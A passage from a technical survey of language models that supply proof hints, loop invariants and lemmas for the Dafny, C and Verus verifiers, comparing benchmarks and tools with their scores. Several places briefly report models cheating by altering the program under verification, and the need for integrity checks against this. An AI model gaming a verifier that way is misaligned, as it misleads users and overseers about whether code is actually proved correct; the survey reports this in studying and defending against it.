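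| A placeholder and six random examples | 51.7% |
| A placeholder and six similar examples | 56.6% |

The placeholder alone raised the success rate more than fivefold. Including the error message as well lowered the success rate. The researchers suspect that the message led GPT-4o to repeat the condition that had failed instead of stating a step towards it. Most of the useful information in the message is the location, which Laurel has already extracted.

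Examples from the same codebase helped even when Laurel chose them at random. The gain was greatest in Cedar, where GPT-4o solved 16.6% of the tasks with a placeholder alone, and adding examples of any kind raised that by at least 30 percentage points. Cedar defines many of its own types and functions, and a prompt with only the lemma doesn't give the model their names.

The evidence for the similarity measure is weaker. GPT-4o solved 82 tasks when given similar examples and 75 when given random ones. Its answers vary from run to run, and the researchers ran each variant only once, so part of this difference could be luck. Two standard ways of finding similar text came closer to the measure's result than random selection did, with 53.6% and 55% of tasks solved. The measure's practical advantage is that it needs neither a Dafny parser nor a second neural network, but the experiment doesn't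 establish that it picks better examples.

Some of the failures were near misses. In one Cedar lemma, GPT-4o called a function named inferArith, which doesn't exist. The codebase has inferArith1 for operators with one argument and inferArith2 for operators with two, and inferArith2 would have been correct. In another case, a lemma about flattening nested lists used the function Flatten nine times. The missing assertion was that xs + ys = ys when xs is empty, but every assertion GPT-4o wrote contained Flatten.

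The tasks are also easier than writing a proof from scratch, since the lemma keeps all its other assertions and the codebase contains many examples. They resemble repairing a proof that broke after an update. On a sample of 13 tasks, Laurel solved more as the share of the codebase's assertions it could draw on rose from 25% to 100%, so a new project would benefit less. *DAISY* (2025) addresses proofs that lack several assertions. It uses a language model to predict where they belong, and combining these predictions with the locations from Dafny's error messages improved the results.

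All the scores in the table come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) still lists DafnyGym as a benchmark for local repairs, but scores for newer models on it are hard to find, so it is unclear how much better current models are at this exact task. Progress since 2024 is easier to follow on another benchmark.

### DafnyBench, where all the hints are missing

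Chloe Loughridge and colleagues published DafnyBench in June 2024. It contains 782 Dafny programs, most of which they collected from the internet. They removed all assertions and loop invariants and kept the code and the specification. A model has to add enough annotations for Dafny to accept each program. The model has more to supply than in DafnyGym, but most of the programs are small and self-contained.

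The scores are somewhat inflated because about 26% of the programs need no hints, according to Mugnier and colleagues, so a tool that added nothing would score about 26%. The best model in 2024, Claude 3 Opus, reached 68%. If it solved all the programs that need no hints, it solved about 57% of the others.

Another tool from 2024, dafny-annotator, has a low score because its results are counted differently. Its developers explain on Dafny's website that the model suggests five annotations and the tool tries each one at every place the syntax allows, without working out where it belongs. The tool keeps the first annotation that Dafny can prove, even if the program as a whole still fails, and repeats the process up to five times. The weakness of this search is that a provable but useless annotation still uses up one of the five rounds. Some programs need only one useful annotation. For example,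 a method that computes the integer square root of N by counting r upwards needs only the loop invariant that r*r is at most N.

The developers held out 326 of a larger set of 1,326 DafnyBench files for testing. Only 83 of the 326 failed verification once their annotations were removed, and the developers tested the tool on those 83. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved 15.7%. After training on other DafnyBench programs and on synthetic ones that GPT-4o had written for about $10, it solved 50.6%. All 83 programs need annotations, so these scores can't be compared directly with scores on the full 782.

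### Pruning wrong invariants

DafnyPro, which Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche presented in January 2026, verified 86.2% of DafnyBench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It allows ten attempts, checks that the model has left the program unchanged, removes invariants that the proof doesn't need, and gives the model a short list of general proof hints.

The first of these aids deals with extra invariants that fail. Dafny rejects a program if any invariant fails, even if the others would have been enough. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a method that takes an array a and a position x. It finds the largest of the first x entries and then searches the rest for a larger one. It returns that entry's position p, or the last position in the array if it finds no larger entry.

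The method keeps p at 0 during the search and sets it to the last position only after the loop ends. The model wrote five correct invariants for the loop and an incorrect sixth, which requires p to be the last position already when the counter i reaches the end of the array. For example, with a = [4, 2, 3] and x = 1, the loop runs until i = 3 because neither 2 nor 3 exceeds 4. At that point p is still 0, but the sixth invariant requires it to be 2.

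Earlier tools sent such an error back to the model, which could waste several attempts repairing a statement the proof didn't need. DafnyPro instead deletes every invariant that Dafny can't prove still holds after an iteration of the loop, then runs Dafny again with the rest. It repeats this until Dafny either proves the postcondition or reports that the remaining invariants are too weak. If they are too weak, DafnyPro restores the deleted invariants, because one of them may have been necessary but badly worded, and lets the model try again. Pruning can't make Dafny accept a wrong program, since Dafny still has to prove the postcondition from the remaining invariants.

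The second aid is a list of eight hints that an expert wrote. One of them concerns loops that go through an array. The invariant describes the part a[..i] that the loop has already processed, while the postcondition describes the whole array, a[..]. When the loop ends, i equals the array's length and the two are the same, but Dafny may not make the connection. The hint tells the model to add this line after the loop:

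```
assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

Like the assertion about [3, 5, 3], this states something obvious to a person and gives the solver a term it would not otherwise have used.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hints added about 10 percentage points on DafnyBench, and pruning added about 3. Repairing the benchmark added another 3.6 points. The original script for removing annotations had deleted only the first line of some multi-line invariants, and the leftover fragments kept 70 of the 782 programs from compiling.

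### Which result was the best before AxDafny

In June 2026, Breen and colleagues' AxDafny solved 725 of the 782 programs, or 92.7%. If those include all the programs that need no hints, it solved about 90% of the others. Breen and colleagues report a lead of 6.5 percentage points over the best earlier result, DafnyPro's 86.2%.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a higher score on the same 782 programs. In its September 2025 tests of newer models, Claude Opus 4.1 verified 89.2% of the programs. The AxDafny paper doesn't include this work in its comparison table or reference list. AxDafny's lead over that result is 3.5 points, or about 27 programs.

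| Date | Method | Model | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Plain loop with error messages | Claude 3 Opus | 68% |
| September 2025 | Plain loop with error messages | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% |
| January 2026 | DafnyPro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% |

Breen and colleagues seem to have overlooked the result from Bursuc and colleagues. Their term "proof-hint baseline" could be read as covering only purpose-built tools, but their table also includes the 68% from the original DafnyBench paper, which used the same plain loop as Bursuc and colleagues.

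The 89.2% is not perfectly comparable either. Bursuc and colleagues kept DafnyBench's original prompts and checks for cheating. Banerjee and colleagues found that these checks miss some cases in which a model has altered the program, so a few of the successes may not be real. The number of attempts also differs. Claude Opus 4.1 had ten, while AxDafny had 20 according to the description of its set-up and 15 according to the results.

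Bursuc and colleagues also report that 96.8% of the 782 programs were solved by at least one of the models they tested. This is higher than AxDafny's score, but it pools the successes of several models with ten attempts each, and some of those models were tested on only a sample of the programs. The figure is therefore better evidence of how hard the benchmark is than of how well any one system performs.

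The scores suggest that the choice of model matters at least as much as the tool around it. Claude Opus 4.1 in a plain loop did better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with all of DafnyPro's aids. Banerjee and colleagues tested DafnyPro only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 85.7%, about the same as 3.5 Sonnet. DafnyPro's hints and pruning might still help a stronger model, though such a model has less room to improve.

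Repeated attempts have consistently helped large models. According to *ATLAS* (2025), Claude 3 Opus solved 53.8% of DafnyBench at the first attempt and 67.8% after several. After each round, AxDafny gives the model Dafny's errors, the previous attempt and a running summary of lessons from earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% in a single attempt without AxDafny and 92.7% with it, while GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting rose from 54.6% to 88.9%. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds. GPT-5.5 reached 92.0% when Breen and colleagues also allowed new helper lemmas.

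Scores are lower when the model also has to write the program. Breen and colleagues had AxDafny produce both the code and the annotations for their 250 programming-contest problems. It verified 56.4%, whereas GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% in a single attempt. AxDafny's success rate was 75% on easy problems, 52% on medium and 28% on hard. The rate kept rising well beyond the first few rounds, unlike on DafnyBench.

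## Loop invariants: proposed by a model, filtered by a verifier

Loop invariants are rare in the Amazon code that Mugnier and colleagues studied, but a verifier can prove little about a loop without one. The number of passes isn't known in advance, so the verifier can't check each one. An invariant lets it check one arbitrary pass and cover all the others by induction.

### The three obligations

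Take a loop "while B do S". P is what holds just before the loop, and Q is the goal, which should hold after it. An invariant I has to meet three obligations:

- **Entry:** P implies I
- **Preservation:** I and B together imply wp(S, I)
- **Exit:** I and "not B" together imply Q

Preservation means that if I holds before a pass, it also holds after the pass. An invariant that meets the first two obligations is called inductive. (Distributed systems need inductive invariants too, with a step by any machine in place of a pass.)

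This loop adds up the integers from 1 to n, where n is at least 0:

```
i := 0;  s := 0;
while i < n {
  i := i + 1;
  s := s + i;
}
assert 2 * s == n * (n + 1);
```

Suppose a language model proposes five candidates: s ≥ 0, i ≥ 0, i ≤ n, s = i\*i and 2s = i\*(i+1). For n = 3, the values are:

| Passes completed | i | s | i\*i | 2s | i\*(i+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
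| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

The candidate s = i\*i is false. It holds before the loop and after the first pass, but when i = 2, s is 3 and i\*i is 4.

The candidate s ≥ 0 is true throughout the loop, but it fails the preservation check on its own. The verifier must check every state in which s ≥ 0 and i < n, including states the program never reaches. In one such unreachable state, i = -5 and s = 0, and one iteration sets both to -4. Adding i ≥ 0 to the invariant excludes these states.

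The candidate 2s = i\*(i+1) needs no such help. A pass adds i+1 to s, so 2s becomes i\*(i+1) + 2\*(i+1) = (i+1)\*(i+2), which is the right-hand side for the new i. But this candidate alone doesn't meet the exit obligation. When the loop ends, the exit condition guarantees only that i ≥ n. That allows i = 5, n = 3 and s = 15, where the candidate holds (30 = 5\*6) but the goal doesn't, since it requires 2s = 12. Adding the candidate i ≤ n rules out such cases, because together with i ≥ n it forces i = n.

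### Houdini: assume everything, then delete

Flanagan and Leino (2001), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, gave an algorithm for filtering such a list with a verifier. Applied to a loop, it works as follows:

1. Delete every candidate that the verifier can't prove before the loop.
2. Assume that all remaining candidates hold before a pass, and try to prove each one after it.
3. Delete the candidates that fail. If there were any, go back to step 2.

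All five candidates hold at i = s = 0. In the first round, s = i\*i and 2s = i\*(i+1) can both hold only if i is 0 or 1. The iteration that starts at i = 1 ends with i = 2 and s = 3, where s = i\*i fails and the others hold, so Houdini deletes s = i\*i. In the second round the other four pass, so the algorithm stops. Together, these four imply the goal when the loop exits.

Houdini has to repeat its checks because a false candidate can make another candidate pass. Suppose the only candidates are s ≥ 0 and s = i\*i. If s = i\*i before an iteration, then s = i\*i + i + 1 after it, which is positive for every integer i. So s ≥ 0 passes the first round, but only because s = i\*i was assumed. Houdini then deletes s = i\*i, and s ≥ 0 fails the second round for the reason given above. The algorithm returns no invariants, although s ≥ 0 is true.

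Whatever Houdini returns is sound. The candidates it keeps hold before the loop, and in the last round the verifier proved that a pass through the loop preserves them, assuming about them only that they held before the pass. By induction, they hold before and after every pass. This argument doesn't depend on where the candidates came from, so random formulas, or formulas from a deceptive model, are just as safe to use as candidates. If the solver times out on a true candidate, Houdini deletes it, which can only make the result weaker.

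A sound set of invariants may still be too weak to prove the postcondition, because Houdini only deletes candidates. If the model hadn't proposed 2s = i\*(i+1), the algorithm would have returned s ≥ 0, i ≥ 0 and i ≤ n. All three are true, but when the loop exits they establish only that i = n and s ≥ 0. DafnyPro's pruning of invariants has the same limit.

### Lemur: a suggestion becomes the next goal

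*Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) combines GPT models with two verifiers for C, ESBMC and UAutomizer. Unlike Dafny, these verifiers try to prove loops correct without being given invariants. Lemur calls the model only when the verifier fails.

One of its examples is a loop that starts with x = 0 and adds 4 to x on each pass. The goal is to prove that x never equals 30. Wu and colleagues adapted this simple-looking problem from a task that 19 of 24 tools failed to solve in SV-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers.

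Lemur keeps a list of goals, which at first contains only the property to prove. For each goal the verifier answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and the answer determines which rules Lemur may apply:

| Rule | Situation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The verifier can't settle goal p | The model suggests a property q, which Lemur assumes for now |
| Repair | q is false, or not enough to prove p | The model corrects or strengthens q |
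| Decide | The verifier proves p from q | q becomes the next goal, without any assumption |
| Backtrack | The verifier can't prove q | Lemur returns to p with another suggestion |
| Success | The verifier proves the latest goal outright | All earlier goals follow, and Lemur stops |
| Fail | The verifier refutes the original property | Lemur reports that the property is false |

In the example, the model might first propose that x is even. This is true but doesn't help, because 30 is also even. The model then applies the repair rule and strengthens the proposal to "x is divisible by 4". The verifier can prove the goal from this, because 30 is not divisible by 4. Divisibility by 4 becomes the next goal, which the verifier can also prove because it is inductive.

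Lemur reports success only after the verifier has proved the last assumption in the chain, but it can safely report failure while an assumption is still in place. Assumptions only remove executions, so any violation that remains is real.

A second success rule can use wrong suggestions. If p follows from a suggestion q and also from "not q", then p holds. This is a case split, but inside a loop it is valid only if q stays true or stays false throughout each execution. Otherwise, assuming q cuts the execution off at one pass and assuming "not q" cuts it off at another, so neither proof covers the whole execution.

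Wu and colleagues tested Lemur on the 133 programs of Code2Inv, a benchmark of small C programs with one loop each. ESBMC alone solved 68. The original Code2Inv tool, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for this task, solved 92. Lemur solved 103 with GPT-3.5 and 107 with GPT-4. The researchers also picked 47 short SV-COMP programs that neither verifier could solve within ten minutes. With a 15-minute limit, each verifier solved one program, and Lemur with GPT-4 solved 25.

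### Quokka: does the invariant save any work?

Lemur's rules do much to rescue poor suggestions. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does not try to rescue them. It prompts the model for one invariant q at the start of one loop, then sends UAutomizer two queries in parallel. One checks whether q always holds, with nothing assumed, and the other checks whether the goal holds if q is assumed. Quokka accepts the proof only if both answers are yes.

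In C, a proposed invariant can alter the program, because "x = 0" assigns 0 to x, whereas "x == 0" compares x with 0. Quokka therefore rejects proposals that contain assignment operators. A list of forbidden operators wouldn't by itself catch a call to a function that changes a variable.

Wei and colleagues measured whether the invariant makes UAutomizer faster, counting the time the model takes to answer. They used 866 SV-COMP programs with loops, which average 52 lines, and nine models. Some of the results are:

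| Model | Invariants proved | Extra programs solved, 60 s limit | Extra programs solved, 500 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt with two examples | 764 | 20 | 2 |

A program counts as "extra" if UAutomizer alone didn't solve it within the time limit. With GPT-5.2's help, UAutomizer solved 710 programs within 500 seconds, but it could solve 709 of those in the same time without help. The invariants mostly save time on programs the verifier can solve anyway.

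Asking GPT-5.2 for eight invariants and keeping the fastest raised the gain to 25 programs at 60 seconds and 3 at 500 seconds. This takes 16 simultaneous queries, so it shortens the wait but uses more computing power. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the number of proved invariants from 710 to 639, possibly because the longer answers used up time. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on invariants that UAutomizer had found raised its count only from 419 to 431.

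Most failures were timeouts, and Wei and colleagues examined 50 of them by hand. The model's invariant was wrong in only 7. In 19 it was identical to the goal, in 4 nearly identical, and in 9 trivial, such as a simple bound on a variable. Another 5 invariants were strong but too hard to prove, and in the other 6 cases the program's assertion was false. So about two thirds of the sampled failures involved an invariant that was true but useless. The share of such invariants among all proposals is probably lower, because the sample includes only failures.

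Such invariants don't help because one of the two queries is still the original problem. If q repeats the goal, that is the first query, and the second is trivial. If q is a trivial bound, it is the second query, and the first is usually easy. A useful invariant makes both queries easier than the original problem.

Whether a restatement is useless also depends on the verifier. One of Wei and colleagues' examples is a summation loop much like the one above, with counter y, sum x and the goal y\*y - 2x + y = 0. The model proposed x = y\*(y+1)/2, which they class as a trivial variant of the goal. But this is also the summation formula, and without it the candidates that survived Houdini would not have implied the goal. Dafny doesn't invent such invariants, so someone has to write the formula down. Adding it doesn't help UAutomizer, which was already trying to prove an equivalent statement. Copying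 the goal works only if the goal is itself inductive. In the earlier loop, the goal 2s = n\*(n+1) is not inductive, because it is false at the start for every n above 0.

### Repairing a failed invariant

An early study, *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025), found that models rarely fix a wrong invariant when given the verifier's feedback. It tested GPT-4o and Mistral Large on 210 problems, allowing 50 answers to each. GPT-4o solved 40% when given only the problem, 49% with general instructions, and 76% when two similar solved problems replaced the instructions. The 76% may overstate the model's ability, because in the one selection that the paper prints in full, the "similar" problem has the same starting values and loop as the one to be solved and differs slightly in the goal.

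The researchers then asked the models to repair two failed invariants for each problem. GPT-4o repaired 6% when the prompt identified the failed obligation, and 16% when it also included a counterexample (variable values that violate the obligation). Mistral Large repaired 4% and 7%, respectively. Some of the successful repairs only removed a stray word that had prevented the solver from parsing the formula.

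Preservation was the hardest obligation. When Akhond and colleagues asked GPT-4o for formulas that met one obligation at a time, it succeeded on 45% of problems for entry, 40% for exit and 15% for preservation. The gap is unsurprising, since "true" always meets the entry obligation and the goal itself always meets the exit obligation. Preservation depends on what the loop body does, although "true" would satisfy it too.

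Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, tried a more specific kind of feedback. Their tool, Loris, checks the model's invariants with Frama-C, a verifier for C. If an obligation fails, the model writes a proof of it in numbered steps. A separate session of the model translates each step into logical implications, and Z3 checks these. Loris then reports to the model which step doesn't follow.

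In one of their examples, a variable a starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 in each of m passes. The counter j starts at 1, and the loop runs while j ≤ m. The goal is to prove that a ends between -m and m. The model proposed that a lies between -(j-1) and j-1, and that j ≥ 1. Both are true, but j ≤ m+1 is missing, the same kind of gap as a missing i ≤ n. When told only that its invariants were insufficient, the model replaced the first one with the goal, which a pass doesn't always preserve, because if a = m, the next pass may make it m+1.

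The mistake showed up in the written proof, where one step went from j > m to j = m+1. Z3 rejected the step because j could be larger. When Loris pointed this out, the model added j ≤ m+1, and Frama-C accepted the program.

Li and colleagues ran Loris five times on each of 460 C programs with a single loop. With GPT-4.1, it solved 445 at least once, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. Two earlier tools, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409 with the same model. Both give the model counterexamples and assemble an invariant from the valid parts of its answers. Loris also solved 45 of 50 further programs with nonlinear properties when it used GPT-4.1, and 47 with its best models.

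Of the 445 programs, GPT-4.1 solved 305 on the first attempt in at least one run, and 140 only after feedback. Each round of feedback also gives the model another attempt, so the diagnosis of faulty steps may not explain the later successes. A comparison with the same number of retries without the diagnosis would separate the two effects.

The translation into logic is unreliable. Li and colleagues inspected 108 translated steps and found 90 correct. One typical error turned an update of x into the equation x = x + 1, which is never true. Such errors can mislead the model and waste time, but they can't make Loris accept a wrong invariant, because Frama-C checks the final answer.

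Some failures came from repairs that made a candidate invariant worse. In one program, a flag determines whether k stays at 0 or j stays equal to 2k + 2. The model proposed "j = 2k + 2 or k = 0". Like s ≥ 0, this is true but not preserved by itself, and it needed an added condition on the flag. After the feedback, the model instead weakened it to a statement about remainders modulo 4, which passed the preservation check but no longer implied the goal.

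Newer models only partly explain the contrast with Akhond and colleagues' 16%. Even with GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the same generation as GPT-4o, 62% of Loris's successful runs needed feedback. Loris also allows several rounds of feedback, whereas the 16% is the success rate of single repairs, and the two studies used different problems.

### What newer models change

The change is clearest on the small benchmarks. *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) paired three of OpenAI's reasoning models with Z3 and reported that each solved all 133 Code2Inv programs. The largest, o1, needed one proposal per program, whereas GPT-4 in Lemur averaged 4.7 on the programs it solved.

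The paper leaves some doubt about how the tool checked these answers. It prints the negations of the three obligations together, followed by a single call to Z3. Z3 would then search for values that violate all three at once, and finding none would not show that each one holds. For example, the useless invariant "true" would pass for every program, because nothing can violate its entry obligation. Elsewhere Bharti and colleagues describe checking each obligation separately, which is correct.

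Their worked example doesn't settle the matter. They state that sn must be 0 when the loop ends, but the invariant that Z3 accepted is i ≥ 1, sn = i - 1 and i ≤ size + 1, which also allows the loop to end with i = 3, size = 2 and sn = 2. Either their description of the goal is incomplete, or the check accepted an invariant it should have rejected. The perfect score is plausible for such small programs, but confirming it would require a rerun with an independent check.

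A newer model alone has made less difference on harder programs. Wei and colleagues reran Lemur on its own set of 47 difficult programs. The original version solved 19 within 600 seconds, and a version with GPT-5.2 solved 20 within 500. Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24, taking an average of 29 seconds compared with 107 for the upgraded Lemur. They conclude that capable models no longer need elaborate procedures to salvage their answers. But part of Quokka's speed comes from running queries in parallel, and the comparison doesn't separate that advantage from the simpler design.

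## VeruSAGE-Bench: case splits and lemmas in Rust systems code

Loop invariants make up less than 2% of the proof text in the verified Rust systems that Yang and colleagues studied. Operating systems and storage systems contain few loops, but their specifications describe many data structures at once. The proofs of these systems rely on lemmas, case splits and special solvers for arithmetic.

Earlier work on language models and Verus focused on loops. AutoVerus, a 2025 system, uses a set of agents (language models with their own instructions) that each refine loop invariants in a particular way or repair one type of error. Its benchmark, VerusBench, has 150 small programs, and loop invariants make up 64% of the lines in their proofs. AutoVerus proved more than 90% of these programs. When Yang and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's o4-mini on tasks from real systems, it proved 20% of them.

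*Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (Zhong and Si, 2025) extended this approach to whole projects. Its tool, RagVerus, searches a project for similar proofs and for lemmas that might apply, and adds them to the prompt. This improved the success rate by a relative 27% on 755 tasks from four Verus projects. Yang and colleagues put RagVerus's success rate on systems code at under 20%.

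### From eight verified systems to 849 tasks

VeruSAGE-Bench draws on eight open-source systems that experts had verified with Verus. They include the operating system Atmosphere, the page-table code NRKernel, a memory allocator, and Anvil, a framework for the controllers that manage clusters of machines. Each task asks for the proof of one function or lemma. Yang and colleagues built a task in three steps:

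1. They ran Verus in a mode that logs every definition it uses for the target, and copied those definitions into a single file.
2. They deleted all proof annotations from the file but kept the code and the specifications.
3. They marked every other function in the file so that Verus assumes its specification without proof.

The assumptions in the third step are mostly harmless because the experts proved those specifications in the original project. The model is not allowed to add its own assumptions.

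An average VeruSAGE-Bench task has 954 lines, of which 498 are specification, and the experts needed 54 lines of proof. VerusBench tasks average 8 lines of specification and 11 of proof. Tasks from Anvil's controllers are the largest, with about 2,000 lines of specification each.

In 460 of the 849 tasks, the experts' proof used helper lemmas. The normal version of these tasks keeps each lemma's statement but deletes its proof, so the model can still see which intermediate facts the experts found useful. A harder "no-lemma" version deletes the statements too, so the model has to work out for itself which intermediate facts to prove.

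### Specialised agents and unfinished proofs

Yang and colleagues interviewed the developers of the memory allocator and the storage system, studied their proofs, and built what they learned into VeruSAGE, an extension of AutoVerus. It has more than 16 specialised agents, including these:

| Agent | What it adds to the proof |
|---|---|
| Case analysis | A split into cases |
| Induction | An inductive argument |
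| Instantiation | An instance of a "for all" statement, or a witness for a "there exists" statement |
| Nonlinear arithmetic, bit vectors | A request to use a special solver for one fact |
| Lemma use | A call to an existing lemma |

One function from NRKernel shows why specialized solvers matter. It takes a number w between 32 and 52 and computes 2^w - 1 by shifting 1 left by w bits and subtracting 1. The postcondition requires the result to be below 2^52. The proof consists of two assertions. The first is that the shifted value is greater than 1, so the subtraction can't underflow, and the second is that it is at most 2^52. Both use Verus's bit-vector solver, which treats numbers as sequences of bits.

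AutoVerus picks an agent by the type of error, but a failed assertion in systems code could require any of 16 techniques. VeruSAGE therefore has a planning agent that looks at the error, the surrounding code and a log of earlier attempts before choosing one. An ordinary program first rules out techniques that can't apply, such as lemma use in a file without lemmas.

Most attempts produce a proof that Verus still rejects. VeruSAGE then has to decide whether to build on this proof or return to an earlier one. AutoVerus kept whichever version had the fewest errors, but this rule can throw away a good case split. Suppose that a solver can't prove that y = x*(x+1) is even, as in the first Dafny example. The proof might then develop like this:

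| Step | What the verifier can't yet prove | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | y is even | 1 |
| Split into even and odd x | y = 2\*((x/2)\*(x+1)) for even x, and y = 2\*(x\*((x+1)/2)) for odd x | 2 |
| Nonlinear solver on the even case | The equation for odd x | 1 |
| Nonlinear solver on the odd case | Nothing | 0 |

The split adds one equation to each branch. When the verifier checks a later statement, it may use the assertions before it, even if it hasn't proved them. It can therefore prove that y is even, leaving only the two equations to prove. Each is easier than the original problem because it doesn't require a search for a witness. But the number of errors has risen from one to two, so AutoVerus's rule would reject the split.

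VeruSAGE accepts a case split if the original error disappears and no new errors appear outside the split. It accepts a nonlinear arithmetic step only if the total number of errors falls. The stricter rule makes sense because such a step aims to prove one particular fact and gains nothing if the special solver can't prove it. Neither rule affects soundness, since VeruSAGE finishes successfully only when Verus accepts the whole file.

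### A general coding agent does better with strong models

Yang and colleagues compared VeruSAGE with a much simpler set-up. They gave a general coding agent, such as GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, a short prompt and let it work as it liked. It could run Verus, read Verus's standard library, and run a task-integrity check, without which the models cheated more often. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and these results come from its revision of November 2026:

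| Model | General coding agent | VeruSAGE's specialised agents |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 (open weights) | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | not tested |

The specialised agents improved the results of the weaker models but worsened the results of the stronger ones. Syntax errors partly explain the difference. With the general agent, 38% of o4-mini's final proofs contained syntax errors, compared with 0.9% of Sonnet 4.5's, so Sonnet needed little help from VeruSAGE's tutorials and syntax repairs.

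VeruSAGE also makes a model fix one error at a time. On one lemma from the memory allocator, Sonnet 4.5 took ten such steps to find the proof, by which time it had exceeded VeruSAGE's 20-minute limit. With the general agent, it added 53 lines to the 52-line file and succeeded on its third try, after two and a half minutes. The general agent had no fixed time limit for these models, which gave it some advantage. Sonnet 4.5 also cost more with the general agent, at $5.60 per task compared with $1.50 with VeruSAGE.

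Even strong models depend on the verifier's feedback. Only 3% of Sonnet 4.5's successes took a single run of Verus, and in one case the model ran Verus 50 times before succeeding.

Memorised proofs probably don't explain the high scores. Atmosphere's code was not public when Anthropic trained the two strongest models, yet Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of the Atmosphere tasks and Opus 4.5 proved 93%, close to their overall rates.

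*EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also tries to help models, by giving them concrete values for which a proof step fails. Verus rarely supplies usable ones. For one attempted proof about finding the largest entry of an array, it generated a query of 7,083 lines, and Z3 returned "unknown". ExVerus instead asks the model to write a short query about the program's own variables. For this program, Z3 then returned the array [-1, -1] with a running maximum of 0, which doesn't occur in the array. ExVerus next asks the model whether the program can reach such a state. If so, the invariant is wrong and needs replacing; otherwise it is too weak and needs strengthening, like the invariant s ≥ 0 in the summation loop.

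With Sonnet 4.5, ExVerus solved 88.4% of VerusBench, compared with 83.6% for a plain loop with error messages. On 68 harder tasks from the HumanEval-Verus collection, it solved 41.2%, compared with 29.4% for the loop. The general coding agent with the same model solved 92% of the 74 tasks that Chenyuan Yang's team extracted from that collection. The teams selected their tasks separately, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that letting a strong model run Verus and read its library freely can help more than a carefully designed repair procedure.

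### What the lemmas were worth

Without the experts' lemma statements, Opus 4.5's success rate on the 460 tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 71% to 57%. Opus 4.5 can therefore find most of the intermediate facts itself, but without the lemmas it cost $52 and took 31 minutes per task, compared with about $14 and 15 minutes with them.

The lower averages cover all 849 normal tasks, including those that never needed a lemma, so part of the increase could come from the choice of tasks. The mix of projects accounts for little of it, since weighting each project's normal cost by its share of the 460 tasks gives an average of about $15. Tasks with lemmas may also be harder than others in the same project, which this calculation can't correct for.

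Anvil's controllers were the hardest project. Opus 4.5 proved 83% of their normal tasks but only 41% of the no-lemma tasks, at $96 each. On one controller task, it stopped without a proof after spending more than $500 and attributed the failure to the solver not connecting the facts.

*SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with newer models by gradually removing the experts' work. Each target has a series of levels, in which a lemma may keep its proof, keep only its statement, or be missing. Level 1 lacks a single lemma's proof, and the last level lacks all supporting lemmas.

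One target is a function that checks whether a list is sorted and contains no value more than twice. The original proof uses 17 lemmas and gives 24 levels. One lemma states that in a sorted list without three equal values in a row, every value occurs at most twice. It relies on another lemma, that the count of a value in two joined lists is the sum of its counts in each. For example, 2 occurs once in [1, 2] and once in [2, 3], so it occurs twice in [1, 2, 2, 3].

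A level that gives the model less help can occasionally be easier. When a lemma's statement is removed, the model no longer has to prove that exact statement and can use a simpler fact instead.

Silva and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 60 targets from six projects, with a budget of $5 per attempt. It solved the last level, rebuilding the whole proof without the original lemmas, for 52 of the 60. But they also report that it can reliably solve only 35% of the levels, meaning that it solves them more often than not.

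The two results are consistent because a few targets have most of the levels. GPT-6 Sol solved every target with fewer than 50 levels, and the eight targets it failed all had at least 86. The longest target, a theorem about four Anvil controllers that share a cluster, has 894 levels, almost a third of the total, and GPT-6 Sol did not get past level 23 on it. If every target counts equally, the average is 90%.

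The budget also limited GPT-6 Sol. Of its 107 failed attempts, 88 ended because the $5 had run out. Opus 4.5 spent about 19 times as much on an average no-lemma controller task, so a larger budget might raise GPT-6 Sol's 35%. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, also reached 35% of the levels, at about a fifth of GPT-6 Sol's total cost. None of its 126 failed attempts used up the $5. It ended 101 of them itself with the proof unfinished, and the other 25 reached a four-hour limit.

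### Proofs longer than they need to be

On the tasks it solved, Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines of proof, compared with 9 for the experts. Few of its lines matched theirs. The median overlap was 6.5%, measured as shared lines divided by all distinct lines in the two proofs. Sonnet used proof by contradiction more often than the experts did. It used the nonlinear solver less often, compensating with arithmetic lemmas from Verus's library.

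One of Sonnet's proofs for Atmosphere shows where the extra lines come from. The claim is that if the first entry of a sequence s is not v, then removing that entry doesn't change whether s contains v. Sonnet first cited a library lemma about removing entries, and then argued by cases:

- **The shortened sequence contains v.** Then v occurs in s after the first entry, so s contains v.
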